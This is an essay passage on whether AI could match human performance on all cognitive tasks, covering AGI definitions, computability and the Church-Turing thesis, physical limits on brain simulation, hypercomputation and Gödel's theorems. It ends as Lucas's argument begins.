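# Could AI match human performance on all cognitive tasks, and which physical limits would matter?

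## What the question asks

Whether a machine could do every cognitive task that people do is an old question in the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI), and part of it belongs to physics and mathematics. A task is cognitive if success depends on the information a system produces or the decisions it makes, as in proving a theorem, and not on bodily strength or what the system feels. A machine with the full human range of such abilities is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). People who think such a machine is impossible have appealed to mathematical logic, the physics of the brain and the role of the body, among other things.

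Much of the disagreement comes from the word "could". A machine that matches people on all cognitive tasks is *possible in principle* if no law of physics or theorem rules it out, whatever resources it would require. It is *feasible* if people could get the matter, energy, time and knowledge needed to build it. It is *within reach of present methods* if more of what AI companies now do, chiefly training large neural networks on large amounts of data, would produce it. A proof that the machine is impossible in principle would settle all three questions, but a proof that it is possible in principle would settle only the first.

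A computer could in principle play perfect chess. Chess has a finite number of positions, so a program could work backwards from every finished game and label each position a win, a loss or a draw. But there are more than 10<sup>40</sup> legal positions, and nobody knows how to build a machine that could list them. Whether some shortcut would make perfect play feasible is an open question. Today's chess programs beat every human player, yet nobody can say whether they play perfectly. People arguing about AI often miss this difference between what is possible in principle and what is feasible. For example, someone who answers "language models will never do that" with "but the brain is a physical system" is replying to the claim that no machine could do it even in principle.

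### Which tasks count

The easy cases are tasks a person can do at a screen, such as drafting a contract, finding a bug or reading an X-ray. All the relevant input and output is text, images or sound.

Tasks that need a body are harder to classify. Cooking in a stranger's kitchen takes arms, but it also takes constant decisions about where to move them, and those decisions are information. It seems fair to give the machine a decent pair of robot arms and ask whether it can control them as well as a cook controls his own. This treats controlling the arms as a cognitive task and leaves out the strength of their motors.

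"All" also includes learning new tasks, since an adult can start an unfamiliar job and be useful at it within a few months. A machine that matched workers on today's tasks but couldn't learn next year's would fall short. How much practice the machine may have is partly a question of resources, so one that needs a thousand times more examples than a person might meet the standard in principle but not be feasible to train.

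Some tasks are human by definition, such as being somebody's grandmother or winning a competition that admits only people. Machines fail these tasks for reasons unrelated to ability, so the failure is not evidence of a cognitive limit. Other tasks are only partly human by definition. If a patient wants comfort from someone who has had the same illness, finding the right words is cognitive, but having been ill is a fact about the speaker's past.

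### Definitions of AGI

Published definitions make these choices differently. *Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues from the AI company Google DeepMind, reviewed nine earlier attempts. One popular version describes a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, but Morris and colleagues objected that it leaves open which tasks and which people. Their own scheme grades a system on generality and performance. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance runs from "emerging" (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human) through "competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "expert" (the 90th) and "virtuoso" (the 99th) to "superhuman" (better than everyone). From "competent" upwards, the comparison is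 with people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of literate adults. The scheme rates the chess computer Deep Blue as virtuoso but narrow. Two grades of generality are rather few, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts a critique by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who proposed five.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, started from the psychology of human intelligence. They count a machine as an AGI once its thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as that of "a well-educated adult". They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew up by working out, over a century of testing, which test scores rise and fall together. The list has ten entries:

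- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each of the ten cognitive abilities is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as an AGI. Motor skill and touch aren't scored because the aim is to measure the mind rather than sensors or limbs. The system also doesn't need the combined expertise of all educated people, so it could qualify without knowing both surgery and tax law.

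Hendrycks and colleagues point out a flaw in their own equal weights. A system could score 90 while being unable to store a single new memory, somewhat like a person with amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) raises the same concern. In people, an extreme deficit in one ability usually causes serious impairment overall, which is a reason not to let strengths elsewhere cancel it out. The ordinary mean of nine perfect scores and a zero is 90, but the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, is 0.

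In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later Google DeepMind group (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) does not use a single number. They also list ten faculties, but theirs include learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing what one knows), and they count motor control as one way of producing output. They would give the same tests to the machine and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then plot where the machine falls in each faculty. They consider a machine below the human median in any faculty to have a significant weakness. Even a machine in the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample contains the full range of human ability.

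The definitions differ most on how much physical ability counts. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives sensorimotor ability half of the generality score, so a system that reasoned flawlessly but had no body would score 0.5 out of 1. Morris and colleagues treat physical skill as a bonus. OpenAI's charter, which they quote, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", without reference to specific faculties.

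Several public disputes depend on which of these one picks. The clearest is whether AGI already exists. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that that year's language models were AGIs because they could handle almost any topic. Morris and colleagues agreed that the models were general but considered them too unreliable, and classified them as "emerging". The systems of 2025 more clearly fell short on the ten-ability test, though *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the test doesn't specify whether a system may wait for a human prompt or must act on its own. Whether AGI requires robots and whether it must first show up in the economy also depend on this choice.

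The choice of reading matters much less to whether such a machine is possible in principle. If physics allows one machine that matches a particular surgeon and another that matches a particular mathematician, it presumably also allows a single system that contains both and hands each task to the right one. The same goes for any other skilled person. The demanding reading, on which the machine does every cognitive task as well as people skilled at it, is therefore no harder to meet in principle than the modest one, though meeting it may take far more resources.

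### Performance, consciousness and understanding

The question concerns *functional match*, which means doing a task as well as humans do it, whatever happens inside the system. Morris and colleagues leave consciousness out of their definition because scientists have no agreed way to measure it. Turing set it aside for a different reason in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing answered that by this standard nobody could know that another person thinks either, and that people avoid the problem by politely assuming that everyone does. He granted that consciousness is mysterious, but he didn't think anyone had to solve the mystery before asking what machines can do.

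"Understanding" is more ambiguous because people use the word in two ways. Some mean an ability that an examiner can test by asking questions. In Turing's imaginary oral exam on a Shakespeare sonnet, the examiner suggests replacing "a summer's day" with "a winter's day", and the candidate replies that it would scan but that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. This kind of understanding is part of performance, so a functional match has to include it. Others mean something inner that could be missing even when every answer is right, so no task score would reveal its absence. John Searle's Chinese room is the famous argument for this view.

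*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) sorts such objections into three kinds: those about which outputs a system gives for which inputs, those about the method it uses to get from one to the other, and those about what it is physically made of. Matching human performance concerns only inputs and outputs. So even if consciousness needs living cells, or a special physical process inside neurons, machines might still match people on every task. Anyone who argues from a theory of consciousness to a limit on machine ability must also show that people perform some task that no unconscious system could do as well.

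### Computable, tractable and FLOP

The mathematical objections need a precise definition of a computer. Turing supplied one in 1936, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Turing Machines* describes it in detail. A *Turing machine* has an endless tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol. A head reads one square at a time, and the machine is always in one of a finite number of states. A fixed table lists, for each combination of state and symbol, what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. For example, a machine with a two-line table can print 010101 forever on a blank tape. In state 1 on a blank square, it writes 0, moves right and goes to state 2. In state 2 on a blank square, it writes 1, moves right and returns to state 1. Machines with longer tables can add, sort lists or do anything else a laptop does, but very slowly.

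A problem is *computable* if some Turing machine gives the right answer to every instance of it, with no limit on time or tape. Some computable problems may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide. Because the definition ignores such limits, a problem that no Turing machine can solve is also beyond any ordinary computer. To conclude that no mechanical method at all can solve it, we need the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can work out whatever anyone can work out by following rules mechanically. Most computer scientists accept this thesis, and Tamburrini (1998), in *Turing machines*, explains that it turns results about one imaginary device into absolute limits on computing agents. The *physical Church-Turing thesis* is a bolder conjecture about nature rather than rule-following. It holds that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process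 to any required accuracy, and it could be false even if the ordinary thesis is true.

The standard example of a problem that no program can solve is the halting problem, which is to determine from a program's text and input whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. There is always a definite answer. Suppose someone had written a program H that always gave it correctly. One could then write another program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. D loops forever if H answers that the program would stop, and stops if H answers that it would run forever. When D is given its own text, H's answer about D is wrong in either case, so H can't exist.

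The proof shows that no single program can get every case right. Many cases are easy, but some are hard for people as well as programs. For example, a program of a few lines can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes and stop when it finds one. It will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have failed to settle that conjecture since 1742. Nobody has shown that people can decide every case, though some have argued from a related result, Gödel's theorem, that human reasoning is not bound by such limits.

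Some computable problems can't be solved in practice because they need too much time or memory. Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if the time and memory it needs grow no faster than some fixed power of its size. If a problem with 100 parts takes 100<sup>2</sup> steps, that's only 10,000 steps. If it takes 2<sup>100</sup> steps, a computer doing a billion billion steps a second needs about 40,000 years, and each additional part doubles the time. Tractability depends on how the worst cases grow, so an intractable problem can still be manageable at the sizes people meet, or when an approximate answer is enough.

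Engineers measure computational work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations done per second. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers by the standard method takes about 2 billion FLOP. A machine running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would finish in two millionths of a second, not counting the time spent moving the numbers.

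### Turing's version, and what could go wrong

In 1950 Turing called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead him. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Typing hides the players' looks and voices, and Turing liked that this separated physical from intellectual capacities. The game is no longer a good test of AGI. Morris and colleagues remark that in practice it often shows how easy people are to fool, and a machine has to hide how good it is at arithmetic to win.

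Turing asked whether any "imaginable" computer could do well in the imitation game, not just the computers of his day. Digital computers are universal: with the right instructions, one of them can mimic any other machine that moves between distinct states. The question is therefore whether a single digital computer could play the game well, given enough storage and speed and a suitable program. He guessed that in about fifty years, a computer with storage of around 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits, some six thousand times what the Manchester computer had, would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes.

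Each of those provisos could fail. There might be no suitable program, because some human task depends on a non-computable process in the brain. In that case no digital computer could do the task, even in principle, though another machine that used the same process might. Or a program might exist but be intractable, so that no increase in speed would be enough. Or a fast program might exist but nobody could find it, because writing it takes a model of human thinking that people can't get from scanning brains or learning from what humans do. Finally, people might have the program but lack the energy, matter or time to run it.

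Only the non-computable process would make a digital match impossible in principle, and establishing that one exists would take a theorem or a discovery in physics. The other obstacles concern feasibility, where the evidence is mostly estimates that can change. Even if none of these obstacles is real, present methods could still fail because they are the wrong methods.

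## The argument that physics allows a machine to match a brain

The main reason for thinking that a machine could match people in principle is that people are physical systems themselves. In steps, the argument goes:

1. A physical system produces a person's cognitive performance. That system is the brain, plus the body that brings it signals and carries out its commands.
2. A computer could simulate the system closely enough that the remaining errors would make no difference to how well it does any task.
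3. A computer running that simulation, with suitable sensors and outputs, would do the tasks as well as the person does.
4. So no law of physics forbids a machine that matches a person on every cognitive task.

Few scientists dispute that the brain and body carry out cognitive tasks. Depending on where it occurs, a stroke can take away speech or the ability to recognise faces. Even someone who believes that consciousness is more than physical can accept that neurons and muscles, obeying ordinary physics, determine what a person says and writes. The philosopher David Chalmers takes this kind of dualism seriously, and Campero and colleagues note his argument that a law of nature might still make consciousness accompany the right computational organisation. The premise fails only if something non-physical changes which neurons fire, and nobody has observed that.

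Simulating a cognitive task can amount to performing it, because the task's output is information. A simulated proof of a theorem, for example, is a proof. The common objection that a simulated storm gets no one wet therefore doesn't carry over to cognitive tasks, since a storm's output is wind and water. Timing is a more serious problem, because matching human performance requires a fast enough computer as well as a correct program. A computer that needed a year to simulate one second of brain activity might eventually write a good novel, but it couldn't hold a conversation or drive a car.

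Most of the dispute, though, is about whether a computer could simulate the brain well enough at all.

### Turing, Deutsch and Chalmers

Turing's 1950 version of the argument started from the universality of digital computers rather than the physics of the brain. That universality covers only machines with distinct states, and he knew that the nervous system isn't one, since a tiny change in the size of an impulse can make a large difference later. He argued that an interrogator in the imitation game couldn't exploit this difference. He compared the brain to a differential analyser, an analogue calculating machine whose answers are always slightly off. A digital computer can't predict exactly what the analyser will give for π, but it can choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, picking 3.14 a little over half the time. Someone reading the answers won't be able to tell which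 machine gave them.

This leaves open what program would do the same for a whole person. In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, Piccinini (2007) quotes Turing's 1948 remark that intelligence takes "initiative" as well as the discipline of following rules. Turing thought researchers still had to discover what initiative is before they could try to copy it in machines.

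David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computation, made a stronger claim in an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012). He wrote that AGI "must be possible" because of the universality of computation. He meant that a general-purpose computer, given the right program and enough time and memory, can emulate in any desired detail whatever the laws of physics make objects do. Searle had complained that people always compare the mind to the latest technology, and that the computer is just the successor to the steam engine and the telegraph. Deutsch replied that universality follows from the known laws of physics and so isn't a metaphor.

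In the same essay he said that the field had made no progress in sixty years. He thought it lacked a philosophical account of how people create new explanations, and that without one nobody could even specify the program. His judgment about progress predates large language models, but the essay shows that someone can be certain that AGI is possible while thinking that nobody has any idea how to build it.

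Chalmers argued in *The Singularity* (2010) that the brain is a machine, that people will have the capacity to emulate it before long, and that if they do, there will be AI. He required only that the emulation reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. The claim that people will have this capacity is a forecast about scanners, computers and neuroscience, and it could be false even if Deutsch is right about physics. Chalmers's argument would therefore establish more than Deutsch's if it works, but it is easier to refute.

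### The Church-Turing thesis and its physical relatives

People often present Deutsch's universality as a version of the Church-Turing thesis, which makes it seem better established than it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997, revised 2023) stresses that in 1936 a "computer" was a person, usually a clerk employed to do calculations. The original thesis is about what such a clerk can do with an *effective method*, which is a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow with pencil and paper, without any insight, to get the result in a finite number of steps.

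The evidence for the original thesis is very good. A Turing machine can follow every rote method that anyone has examined. Church, Turing and others also tried to define effective calculation in quite different ways, and their definitions all covered the same functions (rules that assign an output to each input). Turing still didn't think he could prove the thesis, and he described the status of a closely related one as "something between a theorem and a definition".

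Deutsch's 1985 principle is that any physical system that one could realise by finite means can be "perfectly simulated by a universal model computing machine operating by finite means". Deutsch pointed out that a Turing machine can't perfectly simulate a classical system, such as a swinging pendulum, because the system's possible states form a continuum, whereas a Turing machine moves between separate states. He proposed a universal quantum computer instead and claimed, without proof, that it could simulate every system the principle covers.

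The physicist Michael Nielsen suggests asking for simulation to any chosen accuracy rather than perfect simulation. An ordinary Turing machine may then be enough. The result is the physical Church-Turing thesis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis because Stephen Wolfram proposed a similar idea in the same year as Deutsch. Nielsen also explains that quantum computers don't enlarge the class of processes that a computer can simulate in principle, but they can quickly simulate quantum processes for which an ordinary computer may be hopelessly slow.

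| Claim | What a universal machine can reproduce | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Church-Turing thesis (1936) | Whatever a person can work out by rote | Accepted by most logicians |
| Physical Church-Turing thesis | The behaviour of any finite physical system, to any chosen accuracy | Open |
| Deutsch's principle (1985) | The behaviour of any finitely realisable physical system, perfectly | False for Turing machines, unproven for quantum computers |

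According to the *extended* Church-Turing thesis, which also covers speed, a Turing machine can solve any problem that another device can, in at most some fixed power of the number of steps that device takes. Many researchers expect quantum computers to be a counterexample. If brains relied on large-scale quantum computation, a conventional computer might simulate them too slowly to be useful, in which case the machine would also have to be a quantum computer. The argument from physics would still hold, although the hardware would be different.

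### The Church-Turing fallacy

Even if the brain is a mechanism and Turing machines can do anything mechanical, it doesn't follow that a Turing machine can simulate the brain. Piccinini, following Jack Copeland, calls this inference the Church-Turing fallacy. It uses "mechanical" in two senses. In logic, a mechanical procedure is one that a clerk could follow by rote. In biology, a mechanism is any arrangement of parts that produces an effect, so a stomach counts as a mechanism.

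Some very good thinkers have made this mistake. Piccinini traces it to John von Neumann in 1951. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote in 1990 that a standard computer, with enough memory and time, can compute any "rule-governed" function from inputs to outputs. But the halting problem also has a definite rule, and no standard computer can solve it. Searle, despite his Chinese room argument, also thought it followed trivially from Church's thesis that a brain could be simulated.

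The original Church-Turing thesis doesn't rule out brains that compute things an ordinary Turing machine can't, as a thought experiment shows. An accelerating Turing machine takes one minute over its first step and half as long over each step as over the one before. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2, it completes infinitely many steps in two minutes. To solve the halting problem for a program, it writes "no" on its tape, runs the program, and changes the "no" to "yes" only if the program stops. After two minutes the tape holds the right answer. Now suppose that the laws of nature allowed such machines and that brains contained them. The original thesis would be unaffected, because it covers only what a clerk can compute with pencil and paper.

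The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out that the mathematical theory of computation doesn't cover how abstract computation relates to physical systems. We can draw conclusions about neurons from a theorem about Turing machines only if physics or neuroscience connects the two.

Piccinini also objects that if the physical thesis holds for everything, including stomachs and the weather, it can't explain what is special about minds. This is a fair objection to using the thesis to show that thinking *is* computation, but it doesn't affect the argument about performance. That argument needs only that a computer could reproduce what the brain does, just as a computer can simulate the weather accurately even if clouds don't compute anything.

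### How many states a brain can have

One way to support the simulation premise is to show that a brain has only finitely many states. In 1980 Judson Webb argued that a person has finitely many internal states and can tell apart finitely many situations, so a Turing machine could do the same. Piccinini objected that Webb had given no reason to believe the states were finite in number. Turing had assumed finitely many states only for someone doing a calculation, and the usual equations of neuroscience allow a neuron's voltage to take any of infinitely many values.

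Physics may provide the missing reason. The *Bekenstein bound*, which came out of the study of black holes, limits how much information a region of space can contain. For a system of radius R and total energy E, the number of bits I satisfies

I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. The energy includes the energy in the system's mass, E = mc². A brain of 1.5 kg with a radius of 6.7 cm therefore contains at most about 2.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits, so it can be in at most 2 to the power of that number of distinguishable states.

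Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, give the same bound in units where ħ and c equal 1, and note that a black hole should reach it. A black hole with the radius of a brain would weigh more than seven Earths, so a brain is far below its limit. The figure is an upper limit that depends only on the brain's size and mass, so it would be the same for any 1.5 kg object of that size. It doesn't measure how much information a person remembers or how much detail a simulation would need.

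The finiteness matters because any finite table is computable: a program can store the table and look up the answer. Over a lifetime of bounded length, a person receives one of finitely many distinguishable histories of inputs and responds in one of finitely many distinguishable ways. So for any person, some finite table lists the response they would give in every situation. If chance plays a part, the table can instead list the probability of each response, to as many decimal places as one likes, and the machine can choose a response at random using those probabilities.

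Even if a process in the brain were non-computable, some program could still match the performance of a person with a limited lifespan, because a finite table could list that person's response to every possible input. But the table might be the only program that works, and it would be enormous. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are about 10<sup>1477</sup> possible typed messages of 1,000 characters, while the observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Knowing that the table exists also doesn't help anyone find out what is in it. Similarly, every program shorter than a million characters either halts or doesn't, so the answers form a finite list and some program prints them all, but nobody has a general method for finding that program.

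Finiteness rules out a strict mathematical barrier to matching a person with a finite life, but it does not show that a simulation could be of a reasonable size. That depends on how the brain works and how much of its detail the simulation would need to include.

### Analogue values, noise and chaos

A digital computer stores numbers to a limited number of digits, while the equations for a neuron use real numbers, which can have infinitely many. In theory, that difference can let a machine solve problems that no ordinary Turing machine can. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* describes Fred Abramson's "extended" Turing machines of 1971, which can store any real number on a single square of tape. Such a machine could solve the halting problem by reading the digits of a single stored number. The first binary digit would be 1 if the first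 program halts and 0 if it doesn't, the second digit would be set the same way for the second program, and so on. In theory, neural networks with exact real-number connection strengths also get their extra power from these infinitely many digits.

Real brains can't use this trick, because heat makes every voltage in them fluctuate. A neuron's outer membrane holds electric charge much as a capacitor does, and a capacitor's voltage typically fluctuates by √(kT/C), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and C the capacitance. With a capacitance of 100 picofarads, a plausible value for a whole neuron, this is 6 to 7 microvolts at body temperature. The voltage swings by about 100 millivolts when the neuron fires, so at any one moment it has about 15,000 distinguishable levels. Recording the level takes 14 binary digits, compared with the 24 or 53 in the numbers an ordinary computer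 program uses.

Unless it averages over time, a neuron can't use differences in a signal that are smaller than the noise, because the next fluctuation overwrites them. Averaging takes a hundred times as many independent readings for each extra decimal digit of precision, which is too slow for tasks such as catching a ball. The protein channels in the membrane also add noise by opening and closing at random, so the practical limit on precision is even tighter.

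A brain may well still need some noise, for instance to avoid getting stuck on one idea. Piccinini points out that a Turing machine can't generate genuine randomness, so any genuinely random process refutes the boldest form of the physical Church-Turing thesis, which says that Turing machines can compute everything that nature does. But a simulation only needs noise with the right statistics. Software that produces random-looking numbers is good enough for nearly every purpose, and if it weren't, an engineer could get genuinely random numbers by connecting the computer to a Geiger counter.

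Chaos seems a more serious problem, because small differences in a chaotic system grow exponentially, so a simulation that starts with a tiny error soon diverges from the real system. If errors in simulating a brain grew tenfold every tenth of a second, ten more decimal digits of initial accuracy would extend correct prediction by one second. Piccinini concludes from chaos, randomness and possible non-computable processes that "it is far from true that every physical system can be computationally approximated", at least by any demanding standard.

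He also says, though, that the right standard depends on the purpose. To match human performance, a machine has to write as well as a particular novelist does, but it doesn't have to predict exactly what she will write. Similarly, a weather model can't predict whether it will rain in Leeds three months from now, but it can produce three months of realistic Leeds weather. A simulation also shouldn't have to follow the novelist more closely than an exact copy of her would, and two exact copies in identical rooms would soon write different sentences because thermal noise constantly disturbs the brain's voltages.

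Still, the simulation's errors have to be harmless. If they act like a bit of extra noise, the simulation behaves like the same person on a slightly different day. If they build up in one direction, it may drift into a state that no healthy brain gets into, such as a permanent seizure. Which errors are harmless depends on how neurons, chemical signals and learning fit together, and we can't work that out from general physics. This is where Landgrebe and Smith (2026) object in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They accept that the brain is entirely physical but argue that people cannot obtain an adequate model of it.

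### Physics beyond Turing machines

The simulation premise could also fail if nature contains processes that no Turing machine can even approximate. A hypothetical machine that used such a process to compute what no Turing machine can is usually called a *hypercomputer*. Physicists and mathematicians have proposed candidates for more than sixty years.

The most striking example uses the ordinary wave equation, which every physics student learns. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that a wave obeying this equation in three dimensions can start from a computable state and evolve into a non-computable one. Their starting wave has infinitely many, ever finer ripples. The ripples are so shallow that a program can calculate the wave's height anywhere to any accuracy, but steep enough that no program can calculate its slope. Waves coming in from all sides of a sphere then meet at the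 centre, where the height depends on the slope of the original wave, so no program can calculate that height either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that it's still an open question whether such starting conditions are physically possible. It's hard to see how they could occur in a brain. Sound waves in brain tissue can't have ripples finer than the molecules that carry them, and heat would scramble even ripples much larger than that. The theorem does refute the argument that nature must be computable because its equations look simple.

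Other proposals would fit infinitely many steps into a finite time, as the accelerating Turing machine does. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, called Malament-Hogarth spacetimes, a computer can travel along a path that lasts forever. An observer on a different path needs only a finite time to reach a place where the computer's entire history is in the past. The computer runs a program and sends the observer a signal if the program stops. If the observer arrives and finds no signal, the program never stops. István Németi and his colleagues have argued that this is compatible with accepted physics and that people might one day build such a computer.

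Borsten and Kim argue that quantum effects always spoil the plan. The simplest case needs no curved spacetime. An observer who accelerates away and comes back ages less than a computer that stays behind, so the computer seems to have run faster. But an accelerating observer also feels a glow of heat, called Unruh radiation, that gets hotter as the acceleration increases. Let α be the factor by which the observer speeds up the computation, τ the time that passes for the observer and T the highest temperature the observer can survive. Then, in ordinary units,

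ln α ≤ πkTτ / ħ

At room temperature, this limit allows a speed-up of e to the power of about 10<sup>14</sup> for every second of the trip. That is enormous but finite, and solving the halting problem in this way takes an infinite speed-up. They find similar limits for several kinds of curved spacetime, though part of their wider case rests on unproved conjectures about quantum gravity. Piccinini sets such machines aside because there is little reason to think that something as small as a neural mechanism has access to exotic regions of spacetime.

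The logician Robin Gandy proved a general limit on machines that work in separate steps without any randomness. He assumed, among other things, that their parts can't be smaller than some minimum size and that signals can't travel faster than some maximum speed. Under those assumptions, a Turing machine can calculate anything these machines can. Gandy knew that his proof doesn't cover analogue machines, and it doesn't cover relativistic computers either, so it doesn't rule out every kind of hypercomputer.

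Some results that look like evidence for hypercomputers concern a different question. Toby Cubitt and his colleagues have shown that no general method can decide whether certain model materials have a *spectral gap*, a gap between the lowest energy level and the next one up. They proved this by building the halting problem into the materials' interactions. Faizal and colleagues (2025) go further and conclude from Gödel's theorem and related results that no algorithm could simulate the universe.

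*Provability vs. Execution* (Redden, 2025), a short reply by an independent author, answers with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to the states of their neighbours. A laptop can run it easily, yet no program can tell for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down. So a computer can simulate a system step by step even if some questions about the system's long-run behaviour are undecidable. This is correct, and it also applies to Cubitt's materials. However, Redden then suggests that the Church-Turing thesis explains why nobody has shown a hypercomputer to be physically realisable, which looks like the Church-Turing fallacy again.

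The simulation premise would fail only if the brain used a non-computable process to get from one moment to the next, and that process affected what people can do. Penrose believes that it does, but his argument relies on physics that nobody has yet discovered. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) reports a recent suggestion that the real issue is whether people could ever confirm that a system has non-computable powers. A sufficiently long lookup table could produce any finite record of correct answers, so the evidence would have to come from a well-tested theory of how the system works.

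### An argument without simulation

Even if Penrose is right that the brain does something no Turing machine can imitate, a simpler argument still implies that a machine could match people. Human brains exist, so the laws of physics allow an arrangement of matter that does everything people do. Those laws apply equally to matter that grew in a womb and matter assembled in a workshop, so they also allow an artefact that does the same.

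The machine doesn't have to be a digital computer. If brains depend on some special physical process, engineers could in principle build a device that uses it too, much as they build lasers without simulating light. A functional match only needs a working brain-like device, since people with very different brains manage the same tasks. It doesn't require an exact duplicate of a particular brain, which nobody could make because quantum mechanics forbids perfectly copying an unknown quantum state.

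This argument is very hard to attack because it establishes very little. Taken literally, its conclusion would be satisfied by a laboratory that grew a human brain cell by cell, though most people would call the result a person rather than a machine. The less a device resembles a brain, the more interesting the conclusion becomes, but the weaker the argument for it. Similarly, the existence of birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but not that a machine with fixed metal wings could fly.

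Brains also show that at least one design can run on little power. A human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms and uses around 20 watts, less than an old-fashioned light bulb. A digital simulation of the same brain might need vastly more power, because it would have to calculate step by step what the brain's chemistry does by itself. So the case for low power use is clearest for a machine that works much like a brain, which leaves the least freedom in how to build it.

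Deutsch thought that evolution offers a hint about the know-how required. People can create explanations and apes can't, he argued, so the information for how to do it must be in the fairly small set of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. The entire human genome has about 3 billion letters and would fit in less than a gigabyte. But DNA only works inside a living cell, which already contains the machinery to read it, and a newborn needs many years among other people before it can prove theorems or draft contracts. The genome may therefore leave out much of what produces human abilities, and nobody yet knows how much of the rest a machine would need.

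## Gödel's theorem and the claim that human reasoning is not computable

The best-known attempt to prove that no computer could match people comes from mathematical logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any fixed set of rules for proving facts about whole numbers cannot prove some of those facts, unless the rules contradict themselves. Computers follow fixed rules, so if people can recognise the truths that such rules miss, then people can do something that no computer can, including one that simulates a brain.

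### The two theorems

A *formal system* consists of axioms, which are the statements it starts from, and rules for deriving further statements. The rules must be exact enough that a program can check any proof. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic, whose axioms cover addition, multiplication and proof by induction. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its denial, and *sound* if everything it proves is true.

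Gödel's first theorem is that for every consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic, there is an arithmetical statement that the system can neither prove nor disprove. His second theorem is that no such system can prove the arithmetical statement that expresses its own consistency. Both theorems also apply to far stronger systems, including the set theory in which mathematicians can carry out nearly all their work.

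Gödel's proof turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. Gödel gave each symbol a number and encoded a string of symbols numbered a, b and c as 2<sup>a</sup> × 3<sup>b</sup> × 5<sup>c</sup>. Factorising the code recovers the string. Proofs are longer strings, so they have codes too. A mechanical procedure can check whether one number encodes a proof of the formula encoded by another, and a formula of arithmetic can express this relation between the two numbers.

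Some formulas have a gap for a number, as in "y is even", and we can fill the gap with the formula's own code. One such formula is "no number encodes a proof of the formula you get by filling the gap in formula y with y". If its code is n, we can fill its gap with n and call the result G. Then G is true exactly if the system has no proof of the formula you get by filling the gap in formula n with n. That formula is G itself, so G is true exactly if the system has no proof of G.

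Suppose the system did prove G. Some number would encode that proof, the system could confirm this by calculation, and it would thereby prove that G is false. So a consistent system has no proof of G, which makes G true. (Gödel needed slightly more than consistency to show that the system can't disprove G either. J. B. Rosser later found a sentence for which consistency is enough.)

This reasoning is simple enough to formalize within the system, so the system can prove "if this system is consistent, then G is true". If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which is impossible. The second theorem follows: a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

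A sentence that one system can't prove can be easy to prove in another. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Koellner (2018) describes a hierarchy of systems, each of which can prove the consistency of the one below it but not its own.

### Gödel's own conclusion

In a 1951 lecture, which Koellner analyses, Gödel considered what his theorems implied for an ideal mathematician with unlimited time and attention. He concluded that either no machine can produce exactly the theorems this mathematician could prove, or there are mathematical problems that no human proof could settle.

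Suppose some sound system F proves exactly what the ideal mathematician can prove. By the first incompleteness theorem, F leaves some truth undecided, so the mathematician can't settle it either. Therefore, either no such system exists or there are truths the mathematician can't settle. Gödel called this conclusion a "mathematically established fact". He believed that human reason has no such limit and that the mind is therefore not a machine, but he didn't think he could prove it. He wrote that a finite rule might produce everything people can prove, but that people could then never know with mathematical certainty that all its results were correct.

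### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought that the theorem did refute the view that minds are machines. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued as follows:

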